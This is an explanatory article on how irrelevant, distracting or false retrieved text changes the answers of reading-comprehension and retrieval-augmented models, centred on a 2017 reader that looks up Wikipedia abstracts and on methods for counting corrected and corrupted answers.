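# How irrelevant retrieved text changes the answers of reading-comprehension models

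## Answering questions from retrieved text, and how an answer can change

Question-answering systems return an answer rather than a list of pages, as a search engine would. Asked for Barack Obama's date of birth, such a system should reply "4 August 1961". In their survey *Retrieving and Reading*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) trace the first one to Baseball, a 1961 program that answered questions about American baseball games from a purpose-built dictionary. Many later systems read ordinary prose, such as encyclopedia articles, news reports and web pages. An extra paragraph sometimes supplies a fact the system lacked, but sometimes it leads the system to abandon a correct answer.

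### Finding a passage and reading it

In reading comprehension, the simplest version of the task, the system receives a question and a passage that answers it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a widely used test of this kind, *SQuAD*, by showing crowdworkers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and asking them to write questions, 107,785 in all. Every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", so the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

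Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built a program that answers a question by picking a span of text from a passage. A neural network gives each word in the passage two scores, one for how likely the answer is to begin there and one for how likely it is to end there. The program multiplies the start score of one word by the end score of the same word or a later one, up to fifteen words further on, and returns the span with the highest product. A program of this design always returns a span from the text it is given. When it reads several paragraphs, it compares the spans from all of them, so each added paragraph brings new candidates that could outscore the right one.

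Chen and colleagues also objected that reading comprehension assumes the system is given the right paragraph, which doesn't happen outside a test. In open-domain question answering, the system gets only the question and has to find the text, in their case by searching more than 5 million Wikipedia articles. Their system, DrQA, used a retriever to select texts and a reader to answer the question from them. The retriever compared the words and word pairs in the question with those in each article, gave more weight to rarer ones, and passed the five best matches to the reader. For 77.8% of the SQuAD questions, the answer string appeared somewhere in those five articles, and for the other 22.2% the reader had no correct string to find.

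Newer retrievers often compare meanings instead of words. A neural network converts the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and the retriever ranks the passages by the dot product of their vectors with the question's. Either way, the retriever picks text that resembles the question but may not answer it.

This research often uses three other collections of questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) pairs about 95,000 questions by quiz enthusiasts with documents gathered afterwards, so a document can contain the answer string without showing that it is the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses real Google queries, for which annotators marked the answer on a Wikipedia page or recorded that the page had none. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions meant to require facts from more than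 one article. In one version of the test, the two paragraphs with those facts appear among eight others retrieved by a search on the question.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the modern arrangement in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They gave a language model the question together with a retrieved passage, and the model wrote its answer word by word instead of copying a span. Such a model can use what it learned in training as well as the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, theirs answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A reader that copies spans would have scored zero on those. In later practice, software often pastes the retrieved passages into the prompt of a general-purpose language model, with or without an instruction to answer from them. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use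 What They Retrieve?*, calls retrieval-augmented generation a standard technique for improving factual accuracy. Papers in this line usually call the answering model a generator, but "reader" is also a fair name because it does the same job.

Language models can also answer questions without any retrieved text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this closed-book question answering, after exams taken without notes. Their 11-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers a network adjusts in training) answered 32.6% of Natural Questions correctly, against 25.9% for a model one-fiftieth the size. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose with size in the nanochat family of small models. Giving these models a passage containing the answer raised accuracy at every size, though by a smaller proportion in the larger models.

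### Marking the answers

Many of the experiments score answers automatically with one of the two metrics that Rajpurkar and colleagues used for SQuAD, exact match and F1. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is 1 if the reply equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so if the reference is "April 15", the reply "April 15th" scores 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where precision (*p*) is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference and recall (*r*) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the reply is "monsoon trough", then *p* is 2/2, *r* is 2/4 because "the" is ignored, and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is 0.

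Exact match often rejects correct answers from models that write freely. Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies that it had rejected and judged only 62% to be wrong. The others used different wording, gave a correct answer missing from the reference list, or replied to a question with no fixed answer. One question asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*. The reference was "Kate Mulgrew", and the model replied with her full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. If a model gave the short name before seeing extra text and the long one afterwards, exact match would count this as a lost correct answer.

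Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, and Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, use a looser rule that counts a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere. "George Washington" therefore passes when the reference is "Washington". The rule can be too lenient, since a reply that lists several names passes if one of them is right. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) addresses this by grading replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged reply that offers several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted.

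### The same question, before and after

When a model answers a question, receives more text and answers again, its answer may stay right, stay wrong, go from wrong to right (a correction) or go from right to wrong (a corruption). The first answer is often closed-book, but the model in *Dynamic Integration of Background Knowledge in Neural NLU Systems* (Weissenborn, Kočiský and Dyer, 2017) has a document from the start and makes a second pass after looking up Wikipedia abstracts, the opening summaries of articles.

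A single accuracy figure hides most of this. Take an invented set of 100 questions:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 62% because 10 wrong answers became right and 8 right answers became wrong. A system with 2 corrections and no corruptions would show the same gain, as would one with 40 corrections and 38 corruptions, which hardly anybody would want to use. To tell these systems apart, a researcher has to compare the answers question by question. The 8 corruptions are 8% of all 100 answers but about 13% of the 60 that were originally right, which are the only ones that could be corrupted.

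Matching also avoids attributing errors to the added text that the model would have made anyway. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gives this as the reason for filtering its questions beforehand. Pandey similarly sorts each model's questions into known and unknown, according to whether the model answers them correctly with no text, then examines the two groups separately after adding text.

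Many readers can also abstain, either because the prompt allows it or because a multiple-choice test offers "insufficient information" as an option. A reply can then be right, wrong or an abstention both before and after, so the four outcomes become nine. The important new outcome is a change from a right answer to an abstention. It should be counted separately from corruption because the user loses a correct answer but does not receive a false one. If 5 of the 52 answers that stayed right in the table had become abstentions, accuracy would have fallen to 57% with no additional false answers.

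Whether a model is wrong to abstain depends on the information it had. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sufficient Context* that the ideal model answers correctly when the text and what it learned in training are together enough, and abstains when they are not. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *MisleadQA* that researchers report correct, misled and abstention rates together, since a model can give fewer wrong answers by answering less often.

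### What the added text can be

The text a reader receives may support the right answer, have nothing to do with the question, or fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues use questions like "What was California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015?", to which the answer is $9.00 an hour.

| Kind of text | Sample sentence | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | On 1 January 2015 California's minimum wage was $9.00 an hour. | Supports the correct answer |
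| Unrelated | Dry ice is the solid form of carbon dioxide. | None |
| Distracting | Campaigners in California have called for a minimum wage of $15 an hour. | On the subject, with a tempting figure, but no answer |
| Out-of-scope | On 1 January 2016 California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour. | True, but of another year |
| False | On 1 January 2015 California's minimum wage was $10.00 an hour. | Right date, wrong figure |

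The out-of-scope and false sentences differ by one digit, and both lead to the answer $10.00. Wang and colleagues construct such pairs deliberately, making each false text by replacing the correct value in the gold text with one from a true statement about a different time, place or entity. A model can detect the out-of-scope sentence just by comparing its date with the date in the question, but it needs another source for the right figure to detect the false one.

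These categories overlap, and researchers define them differently. Cuconasu and colleagues call a document distracting if it is close in meaning to the question but lacks the answer. In their example, the question asks for the colour of Napoléon's horse and the passage is about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. Under the definition in *MisleadQA*, that passage is out-of-scope text because it is true of a different horse. The definition also covers an example from Amiraz and colleagues, in which the question asks for Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and the passage gives his son Robert's. Out-of-scope text is probably best treated as a well-defined type of distracting passage, one that is true and contains an identifiable wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues also treat distraction as a matter of degree, so one passage can distract a given model from a given question more than another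 does.

"Irrelevant" can mean either text with no bearing on the question or any text that lacks the answer. The second sense includes the passage about Joséphine's horse. Joren and colleagues raise a similar problem with "relevant", which researchers use for anything from text that contains the answer to text that only shares a topic with the question. A finding that irrelevant text harms a model's answers therefore means different things depending on which kind of text the experimenters used.

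The difference affects whether it would help to filter out off-topic passages. If sentences like the one about dry ice cause readers to lose right answers, almost any surplus text is a hazard, and filtering ought to help. If sentences like the one about 2016 are the cause, the filter would let them through because they are on topic, and a retriever that got better at matching the question's subject might even fetch more of them. So when added text makes a right answer wrong, it is important to know whether that text was unrelated to the question or looked like evidence for a different answer.

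## A reader that looks up Wikipedia abstracts before its second pass

When Weissenborn and colleagues did this work, readers had only the background knowledge stored in their parameters during training. No training collection covers everything, and facts change after training ends. Even a simple inference can depend on a missing fact. A reader needs the information that an abdication is a king's resignation to infer that King Farouk signed his abdication if he signed his resignation. The three researchers, one at the German Research Center for AI and two at DeepMind, built a system that looks up such information while it works on a question.

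Weissenborn and colleagues released their paper in 2017 and revised it in August 2018. Few people would build a reader this way now, but this reader's arithmetic is simple enough that one can trace how a single word in an abstract affects the answer, which is much harder with a large language model.

### What the system looks up

The system starts with a question and a document. TriviaQA documents average 2,895 words, so the system cuts them into paragraphs of up to 600 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and keeps the six whose wording is closest to the question's.

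The system then searches for general knowledge in ConceptNet, which *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes as a graph that connects words and phrases by labelled links. Its sources include experts, volunteers and online games. A simple rule turns each link into a sentence, or assertion, so the link from "abdication" to "resignation" becomes "Abdication is a resignation." The system collects assertions that connect a word or phrase in the question with one in the document, and it ranks rarer ones higher. An assertion's score is 1 divided by the product of the number of assertions with the same subject and the number with the same object. For example, counts of 10 and 20 give a score of 1/200. The system keeps at most the 50 highest-scoring assertions.

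After reading all this, it makes its first pass and lists its 16 best answers. For each answer, it finds the three Wikipedia entries to which that string most often links and takes the first 50 tokens of each entry's abstract, for a total of at most 48 abstracts and 2,400 tokens. Weissenborn and colleagues took three entries per string because names are ambiguous. "Mercury", for instance, could mean a planet, a metal or a Roman god, and the most popular entry might be the wrong one. They accepted that the reader would then have to choose which text to use.

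One example is a TriviaQA question about which island Prince Philip was born on. The answer after the first pass was Denmark, and the other candidates included Corfu, Greece and Vanuatu. The abstract for Corfu describes it as a Greek island in the Ionian Sea, and the answer after the second pass was Corfu, which is correct.

The system searches only for the candidate strings, so the question doesn't directly affect which abstracts it retrieves. Most of the candidates are wrong. If one of the 16 is right, up to 45 of the 48 abstracts belong to wrong answers, and even the right string can bring in two namesakes. Some of this text is still useful. For example, an abstract that describes Denmark as a Scandinavian country is evidence against Denmark when the question asks for an island. But the procedure also ensures that the system regularly retrieves text that has little or nothing to do with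 the question.

### How an abstract changes the reading of the document

Like most neural readers, the system represents each word as a vector, of 150 numbers in the TriviaQA experiments and 300 in the others. A word starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. This initial vector combines one learned beforehand from how people use the word in a large collection of text with another that the system computes from the word's spelling. The system then revises its vectors in four steps, as it reads the document, the question, the assertions and finally the abstracts. The order made little difference in preliminary experiments.

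Each step begins with a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). This network goes through a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary of what it has passed, so its output for a word depends on the words around it. If *x* is the sequence of word vectors for one abstract, the new sequence is:

*x̂* = ReLU(FC(BiLSTM(*x*)))

FC is a fully connected layer, which multiplies its input by a grid of trained weights and adds a trained constant, the bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

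Next the system collects every occurrence of a word *w* across all the abstracts. It matches words by lemma, or dictionary form, so "islands" counts as an occurrence of "island". At each position in the vector, it keeps the largest number from any of these occurrences, an operation called max-pooling:

*ê* = max { *x̂ₖ* : lemma(*xₖ*) = lemma(*w*) }

Finally, a gate *u* determines how much of the word's old vector *e* to keep and how much of the pooled vector *ê* to mix in:

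*u* = sigmoid(FC(*e*, *ê*))

*e*′ = *u* × *e* + (1 − *u*) × *ê*

The sigmoid function converts any number *z* to 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which is between 0 and 1. The gate has a separate value for each position in the vector. If a word does not occur in the abstracts, its vector stays the same.

Weissenborn and colleagues set the gate's bias to 1 at the start of training so that the early changes would be slight. If the weighted inputs contribute nothing, the gate is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. At a position where the old value is 0.2 and the pooled value is 1.0, the new value is 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 1.0, or about 0.42. These figures describe only the starting point, because training adjusts the weights and the bias. A gate of 0.95 would change the value at the same position from 0.2 to 0.24, and a gate of 0.12 would change it to 0.90.

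An unrelated abstract can affect the answer through any word it shares with the question or the document. In the Prince Philip example, suppose that another candidate is a place name, and that one of its three entries is about a railway station with an "island platform", which has no bearing on where anybody was born. Suppose also that, at one position in the vector for "island", the old value is 0.2, the Corfu abstract gives 0.3 and the station abstract gives 1.0. The system keeps the larger of the two new numbers, 1.0, and the position moves to 0.42, whereas without the station abstract it would have moved only to 0.23. The station abstract would have had less effect if the system had averaged over many abstracts instead of taking the maximum.

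Because the system has only one vector for "island", the change applies wherever the word appears in the question and the document. On the second pass through the document, the LSTM also spreads the effect to neighbouring words. If Corfu and Denmark had similar scores at first, a few changes like this might reverse their order. Common words can also affect the scores, since almost every abstract contains "is", "a" and "the", and the equations treat them like any other word.

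Training should suppress some of this interference. The system encountered surplus abstracts throughout training, so it could learn to produce low values for unhelpful occurrences or to keep the gate nearly shut against them. But it learned only from the correct answers, with no labels showing which abstracts were helpful. The gate also has limited information, because it receives only a single word's old and pooled vectors, and pooling has already erased which abstract each number came from.

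### The answer still comes from the supplied document

After the system revises its vectors for the last time, another bidirectional LSTM uses them to process the question and the document. The system then uses start and end scores to choose an answer span, as DrQA does, and limits spans to about 8 tokens on TriviaQA and 16 on SQuAD.

These scores cover only the words of the document, so the abstracts can raise or lower the rank of a string that is already there but cannot supply a new one. If the document had never mentioned Corfu, no abstract could have made the system answer "Corfu". In DrQA, by contrast, extra paragraphs bring in new candidates. This system's second pass scores every span in the document again, so in principle the final answer could come from outside the original 16 candidates. Its corruptions always occur because the abstracts changed how it reads the document, and it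 then replaced the right string with another from the same document.

The test also supplies the documents, which makes the task narrower than open-domain question answering. For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues gathered web pages by using each question as a search query, and Wikipedia articles by looking up the people, places and things that the question mentions. They discarded every document that lacked the answer string, so the string is somewhere in the supplied documents, although the system may drop the paragraph that contains it. An annotator checked a sample and found that the documents contained the facts needed for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia articles and 75.4% of those with web pages.

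In the 2017 experiments, the abstracts always supplemented a document that somebody had already chosen, so the results show little about what happens when a retriever finds nothing useful. Chen and colleagues tested DrQA on the harder task of finding the articles as well as reading them.

### What the abstracts added to the scores

Weissenborn and colleagues added one kind of text at a time to measure how much each contributed. The figures below are F1 scores on the development sets, which are questions researchers set aside for checking a system while they build it. TriviaQA's Wikipedia version groups each question with all its articles, 1.8 on average, while the web version treats each pairing of a question and a web page as a separate case.

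| Text used to revise the word vectors | SQuAD | TriviaQA Wikipedia | TriviaQA Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
| Document and question | 78.6 | 65.5 | 68.7 |
| Document, question and assertions | 79.7 | 67.1 | 70.3 |
| Document, question, assertions and abstracts | 79.7 | 69.5 | 72.7 |

The abstracts raised F1 by 2.4 points on both versions of TriviaQA. Weissenborn and colleagues reported the best of three training runs for each model, with different random starting points, but the runs differed by less than a point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The abstracts account for only about a third of the total improvement on TriviaQA. The largest part came from revising the vectors with the document and question alone.

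On SQuAD the abstracts made no difference to F1, and the paper offers no explanation. The type of answer may be one reason. Joshi and colleagues examined 200 TriviaQA questions and found that 92.85% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so looking up a candidate answer will usually lead to an article about it. A SQuAD answer can be any phrase in a paragraph, and many phrases have no article. The SQuAD questions were also written from the paragraph, which leaves less for an encyclopedia to add.

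However, the results on both tests are net figures, which combine the answers that the abstracts corrected with those they made wrong. Weissenborn and colleagues read 25 changed answers by hand, and nearly half had gone from right to wrong.

The paper describes the first pass as the model without Wikipedia and the second as the model with it, but does not state whether both used the same trained weights. If they were separate models, some answers may have changed because of differences in training rather than the abstracts.

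On the TriviaQA test sets, the full system scored 69.9 with Wikipedia articles and 72.8 with web pages. A contemporary system by Christopher Clark and Matt Gardner, who trained their reader on several paragraphs at once, including some without the answer, scored slightly lower, at 68.9 and 71.3. On a smaller TriviaQA test set, a few hundred questions whose documents a person has checked, the full system scored higher than theirs on Wikipedia articles (77.4 to 72.9) but lower on web pages (82.0 to 83.7). On SQuAD it was well behind the best systems of the time, which had reached about 87. Weissenborn and colleagues had deliberately used a simple reader because they wanted to show what outside knowledge could add rather than to compete on SQuAD.

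### Does the content of the text matter?

Reading more text takes more computation, which alone might have improved the answers. To test this, Weissenborn and colleagues gave the basic reader a second LSTM layer, making it similar in size and amount of computation to the version that revises its vectors with the document and question. The extra layer did not improve performance, so a larger network does not explain that version's gain.

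They did not run a similar control for the abstracts. It would have been useful to replace the 48 abstracts with others chosen at random and count how many right answers became wrong, or to keep the name at the start of each abstract and scramble the rest. An abstract usually begins with the name of its subject, so looking up "Corfu" almost certainly changes the vector for "Corfu" but leaves the vectors for many other words in the document unchanged. In principle, the second pass could use this difference as a sign that Corfu was a leading candidate, even if the rest of the abstract were gibberish. The ablation cannot separate that effect from the benefit of learning that Corfu is an island.

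When the researchers took a model trained with ConceptNet assertions and withheld them at test time, its F1 on SQuAD fell by 4 points, although adding them had raised the score by only 1.1. The model therefore did worse than one that had never had any assertions. It had evidently come to depend on them, and a reader that depends on outside text is vulnerable when that text is missing or bad.

Weissenborn and colleagues also withheld one type of assertion at a time. Overall performance fell most when they removed assertions that merely describe two things as "related". They think these assertions help mainly by connecting distant parts of the input. If so, a sentence with very little content can influence this system just because of the words it contains, and an unrelated abstract would harm its answers in the same way.

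The content of an assertion can also matter, as the researchers showed with a different task, textual entailment. In this task, the system decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At test time the researchers swapped "synonym" and "antonym" in the assertions. One pair of sentences described a man's style as one that "seems amateurish" and then stated that he "didn't look like an amateur". Given the assertion that "look like" is a synonym of "seem", the model correctly classed the pair as a contradiction. Given the assertion that they are antonyms, the model changed its answer to entailment. The swap reduced performance by about 10% on the examples with a synonym or antonym assertion.

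Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that the system had "learned to trust the presented assertions". They saw this as a good sign, and it is when the assertions are true. The swapped assertions, however, were false statements about the words on which the answer depended, so the experiment is good evidence that the model follows false text that bears directly on the problem. It provides almost no evidence about irrelevant text. It also tested short assertions on sentence pairs, so the 10% figure cannot be carried over to Wikipedia abstracts and trivia questions.

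### From special architectures to prompts

Within a few years, researchers could add encyclopedia text without designing a special network to process it. Transformers, the networks behind BERT and later language models, let every word in the input directly influence every other word, so a background sentence no longer needs to share a word with the document to change how the model reads that document.

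Pan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Question Answering with External Knowledge*, used BERT to answer multiple-choice science questions. Their system first matched each concept to the right Wikipedia article, for example Mercury the planet instead of mercury the element. It added Wikipedia sentences about each concept to an existing collection of science text, retrieved up to 50 sentences for each answer option and gave them to BERT as ordinary input. Adding the Wikipedia sentences raised accuracy from 71.9% to 73.3% on the easier of two sets of exam questions and from 44.1% to 45.0% on the harder one.

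*Contextualized Representations Using Textual Encyclopedic Knowledge* (Joshi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest successor to the 2017 system. Its reader, based on a transformer called RoBERTa, takes 512 tokens at a time. The team reserved 384 for the question and passage and filled the other 128 with sentences from Wikipedia articles about things mentioned in either. The retriever ranked these sentences by how many words and short phrases they shared with the question, so the reader's background text now depended partly on the question. In one example, the answer is the pen-name of a gossip columnist in the *Daily Express*. The passage mentions a "William Hickey column" without explaining the name, and a background sentence identifies William Hickey as the pseudonym on the paper's gossip column. As in the 2017 system, the answer had to come from the passage.

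Compared with models that had the same amount of training but no background sentences, this raised F1 on the TriviaQA test sets by between 1.6 and 3.1 points:

| Reader and test set | Without background | With background |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, Wikipedia | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Smaller model, Web | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Larger model, Wikipedia | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Larger model, Web | 85.5 | 87.2 |

Part of the improvement came from an extra stage of training on text with background sentences attached. Without that stage, the gains were between 1.0 and 1.9 points. The added sentences also contained the answer string for 75% of the Wikipedia development questions on which the new reader did better, and they sometimes stated the relevant fact more plainly than the passage did.

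Adding more background did not always raise scores. With all 512 tokens given to the question and passage, the smaller model scored 72.8 on the Wikipedia development set. Using 128 of them for background raised this to 74.2, but using 384 reduced it to 68.1. That left only 128 tokens for the question and passage, so the model may have lost useful parts of the document, and the drop is not clear evidence of distraction. The larger model's score also fell with background, from 67.6 to 66.2, on a set of questions that require arithmetic. Encyclopedia sentences probably help little with such questions, but the passages were again shorter too.

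Joshi, Lee and colleagues also listed the 2017 system's results for comparison. The smaller RoBERTa model, with no lookup and no extra training, scored 71.7 on Wikipedia and 81.4 on Web, compared with 69.9 and 72.8 for the 2017 system with abstracts. General training on large amounts of text had improved scores more than the special architecture had.

Language models later made the additional training unnecessary too. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier methods were not widely used because they required changing and retraining the model. They simply put the retrieved text before the model's normal input. With two retrieved passages, the exact-match score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 54.8% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 12.0% to 31.0% on Natural Questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic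 Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (November 2026) described this method as the default way to combine a model with retrieved text.

Some systems built on large language models still use a second pass. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer a question from retrieved paragraphs, then used the question and that answer together as a new search query. One question asked for the height of the footballer who won an Australian award in 2015. The model's first response correctly identified him as Jesse Hogan but gave his height as 198 cm. The new search found a paragraph about Hogan, and the second response gave the correct height, 195 cm. On 500 HotpotQA questions, the second pass raised accuracy, as judged by a language model, from 65.5% to 71.2%, and two more passes raised it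 only to 73.4%. Tang and colleagues also describe newer systems, called agents, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

A prompted model can usually write any answer, so it can repeat a wrong name or number that appears only in a retrieved paragraph, a mistake the 2017 system could not make.

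## Evidence from changed answers read by hand

Weissenborn and colleagues read 25 changed answers by hand. Of these, 14 had changed from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. The suggestion that unrelated text caused most of the 11 new errors comes from this sample.

### What the abstracts contained

The only case printed in the paper is the Prince Philip question, where the answer changed from Denmark to Corfu. The abstracts contained evidence against Denmark, and also against Greece, which they describe as a transcontinental country.

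None of the printed extracts mentions Prince Philip, so the model could not have answered the question from them alone. They also don't single out Corfu, because the abstract for Vanuatu, another candidate, describes "a Pacific island nation". Something in the supplied document must have favoured Corfu over Vanuatu. The abstracts probably just removed Denmark's lead over the other candidates.

The researchers sorted the 25 cases by what they found in the abstracts:

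| Change | Cases | What the abstracts contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 11 | Obvious information supporting the correct answer |
| Wrong to right | 3 | Not described |
| Right to wrong | 8 | No obvious information |
| Right to wrong | 3 | Plausibly relevant information in the correct answer's abstract |

They took the 8 cases as a sign that the model "had difficulty coping with unrelated background information".

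In the other 3 corruptions, the system had the right answer, read an abstract that supported it, and changed it anyway. The sample therefore contains no reported case in which plausible evidence for a wrong answer misled the model. This is surprising, since most of the abstracts the system reads belong to wrong answers, and some of them ought to make a wrong answer look plausible.

The researchers may not have looked for such cases, however. For the corrections, "obvious information" meant information that supported the correct answer. If they applied the same test to the corruptions, they would have missed any abstract that supported the wrong answer. Suppose the system had switched from Corfu to Vanuatu. Corfu's abstract contains relevant information, so this would count as a failure to use good evidence, even though the words "island nation" in Vanuatu's abstract are a plausible reason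 for the mistake. Weissenborn and colleagues did not print any of the 11 corruptions, so nobody else can check how they classified them.

### How much 25 cases can show

Eight of the 11 corruptions (73%) had no obvious explanation, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 43% to 90%. The 14 corrections and 11 corruptions alone do not show that the abstracts helped more often than they hurt. If corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time.

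Both calculations assume that the 25 cases are a random sample, but the paper does not describe how the researchers chose them. They might have drawn them at random, taken the first 25 they found, or looked for a similar number of each kind. The paper also does not state how many people read the cases or what they counted as obvious.

A bigger problem is that most corruptions would probably lack an obvious explanation whatever caused them, because encyclopedia abstracts are mostly true and seldom support a wrong answer to a trivia question. Random disturbances do more harm than good when a reader is usually right. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong unless the new string is also acceptable, while a wrong answer becomes right only if the system happens to produce a correct string. If the 3 undescribed corrections also had no obvious explanation, there were 8 unexplained corruptions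 and 3 unexplained corrections. Either unrelated abstracts or retraining the same network from a different random starting point could produce that pattern.

The sample is better evidence that useful abstracts help. The researchers found relevant information supporting the correct answer in 11 of the 14 corrections but only 3 of the 11 corruptions. With a random sample, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). However, the researchers presumably knew which way each answer had changed when they judged the abstracts, and knowing that an answer had improved may have made it easier for them to find a reason for it.

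### What the split would imply for all the answers

If the 2.4-point rise in F1 on TriviaQA were a gain in accuracy and the 14 to 11 split were typical, every 25 changes in correctness would add a net 3 right answers, or 12% of the changes. To gain 2.4 points, the second pass would have to change the correctness of 2.4/0.12, or 20%, of all answers, correcting 11.2% and corrupting 8.8%. If about two-thirds of all answers were right after the first pass, the second pass would corrupt about 13% of those right answers.

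That would be a very unstable reader, but the estimate depends heavily on the split between corrections and corruptions. The 95% interval for the share of changes that are corrections runs from 37% to 73%. At 73%, the system would gain 2.4 points by changing the correctness of only about 5% of answers, and it would corrupt about 1.4% of all answers. At 50% or less, it would gain nothing. F1 also gives partial credit, so some of the improvement could have come from answers that got closer to the reference without becoming fully correct. If the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of corrections and corruptions, the split can't be used to estimate how often either occurs.

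### Testing whether an abstract caused the change

To find out whether an abstract caused a corruption, a researcher could run the second pass again without it. If the right answer came back, the mistake depended on that abstract. The researcher could then replace the abstract with one of the same length from an unrelated question. If the answer stayed wrong with several such replacements, almost any extra text would be enough to cause the mistake. If the right answer returned, something in the original abstract must have contributed to the mistake, and it would be worth rereading for a misleading detail.

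This system would also require removing abstracts in groups. The network keeps only the largest values for each word, so removing one of two abstracts that push "island" in the same direction may make little difference. Both passes would have to use the same trained weights.

*CUE-R* (2026) describes a later test of this kind for language models, which removes, replaces or duplicates one retrieved passage and compares the results. In one HotpotQA case, the small model Qwen-3 8B gave 1970 as the birth year of a manga illustrator born in 1962. With one passage replaced, it answered 1968, and its confidence score rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Both answers are wrong, so counting only the answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong would miss this change.

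Experiments on language models need another control because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) measured this variation using 400 questions from Natural Questions and passages retrieved from a web index before and after it was expanded from one section to seven. The model answered each question twice with each set of passages. Its answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time between the two sets and 10.9% of the time within the same set. So about half of the apparent effect of the new passages was ordinary variation between runs.

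On 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers given before the expansion agreed with each other, as did the two given after it, but the meaning changed from the first pair to the second. These cases are the most worth reading by hand. Many of the other changes could have happened without the expansion, and someone looking for their cause in the passages might well find one even if the passages had no effect.

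### A second pass with no added text

Rereading can corrupt answers even when there is nothing new to read. Gangi Reddy, Sultan and colleagues (2020), in *Answer Span Correction in Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained a second model to look at the same passage with the first model's answer marked, then keep that answer or choose a better span. It altered 450 of the 3,456 answers in a Natural Questions development set:

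| Change | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 109 |
| Right to wrong | 43 |
| Right to another right answer | 45 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 253 |

About 24% of the changes corrected an error and just under 10% introduced one. The first model had an exact-match score of 61.2%, or roughly 2,100 right answers, so the changes made about 2% of its right answers wrong. This reader was a different kind from the 2017 system, so that 2% should not be subtracted from the earlier system's corruptions. But the result does show that a second pass can make some right answers wrong without any unrelated text.

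These counts come from exact match, and most people would accept both models' answers in the two corruptions that Gangi Reddy and colleagues printed. Asked where the cones in the eye are located, the first model answered "in the retina" and the second shortened this to "retina". Asked who sang a television theme song, the first model gave the singer's full name, and the second added his year of birth and professional name.

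Weissenborn and colleagues did not report whether they judged correctness by eye or by exact match, so a few of their 11 corruptions could be of this kind. This is less likely on TriviaQA, where most answers are titles of Wikipedia articles and it is clearer where a span should begin and end.

### Tracing wrong answers to their source

Shao and colleagues, whose system uses its first response to search again, read failures instead of changed answers. They randomly drew 20 HotpotQA questions from those marked wrong after the second pass. In 5, the scoring had rejected a correct answer. In 2, the system had retrieved everything it needed but reasoned badly. The other 13 involved problems with retrieval. In 10 of those, completely wrong reasoning on the first pass had misdirected the second search, and in 3 the reasoning was partly right but the search still missed something.

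The researchers also noticed that distracting passages could lead the model to a wrong answer after the first search. One question was how many people could sit in the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior ice hockey team. The first search returned the arena's name but not its capacity, along with an article about a different arena in Maine that had 5,948 seats. The model answered 5,948. The second search returned the right article, and the model changed its answer to 3,677.

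The article about the other arena is out-of-scope text, and it is easy to identify as the source of the error because it contains the wrong number. An unrelated passage usually doesn't contain the wrong answer, so people who read cases by hand will tend to find the errors caused by distracting passages and can only infer the ones caused by unrelated text. The 20 failures also can't be used to calculate a corruption rate, because Shao and colleagues did not report which of those questions the system had answered correctly on the first pass.

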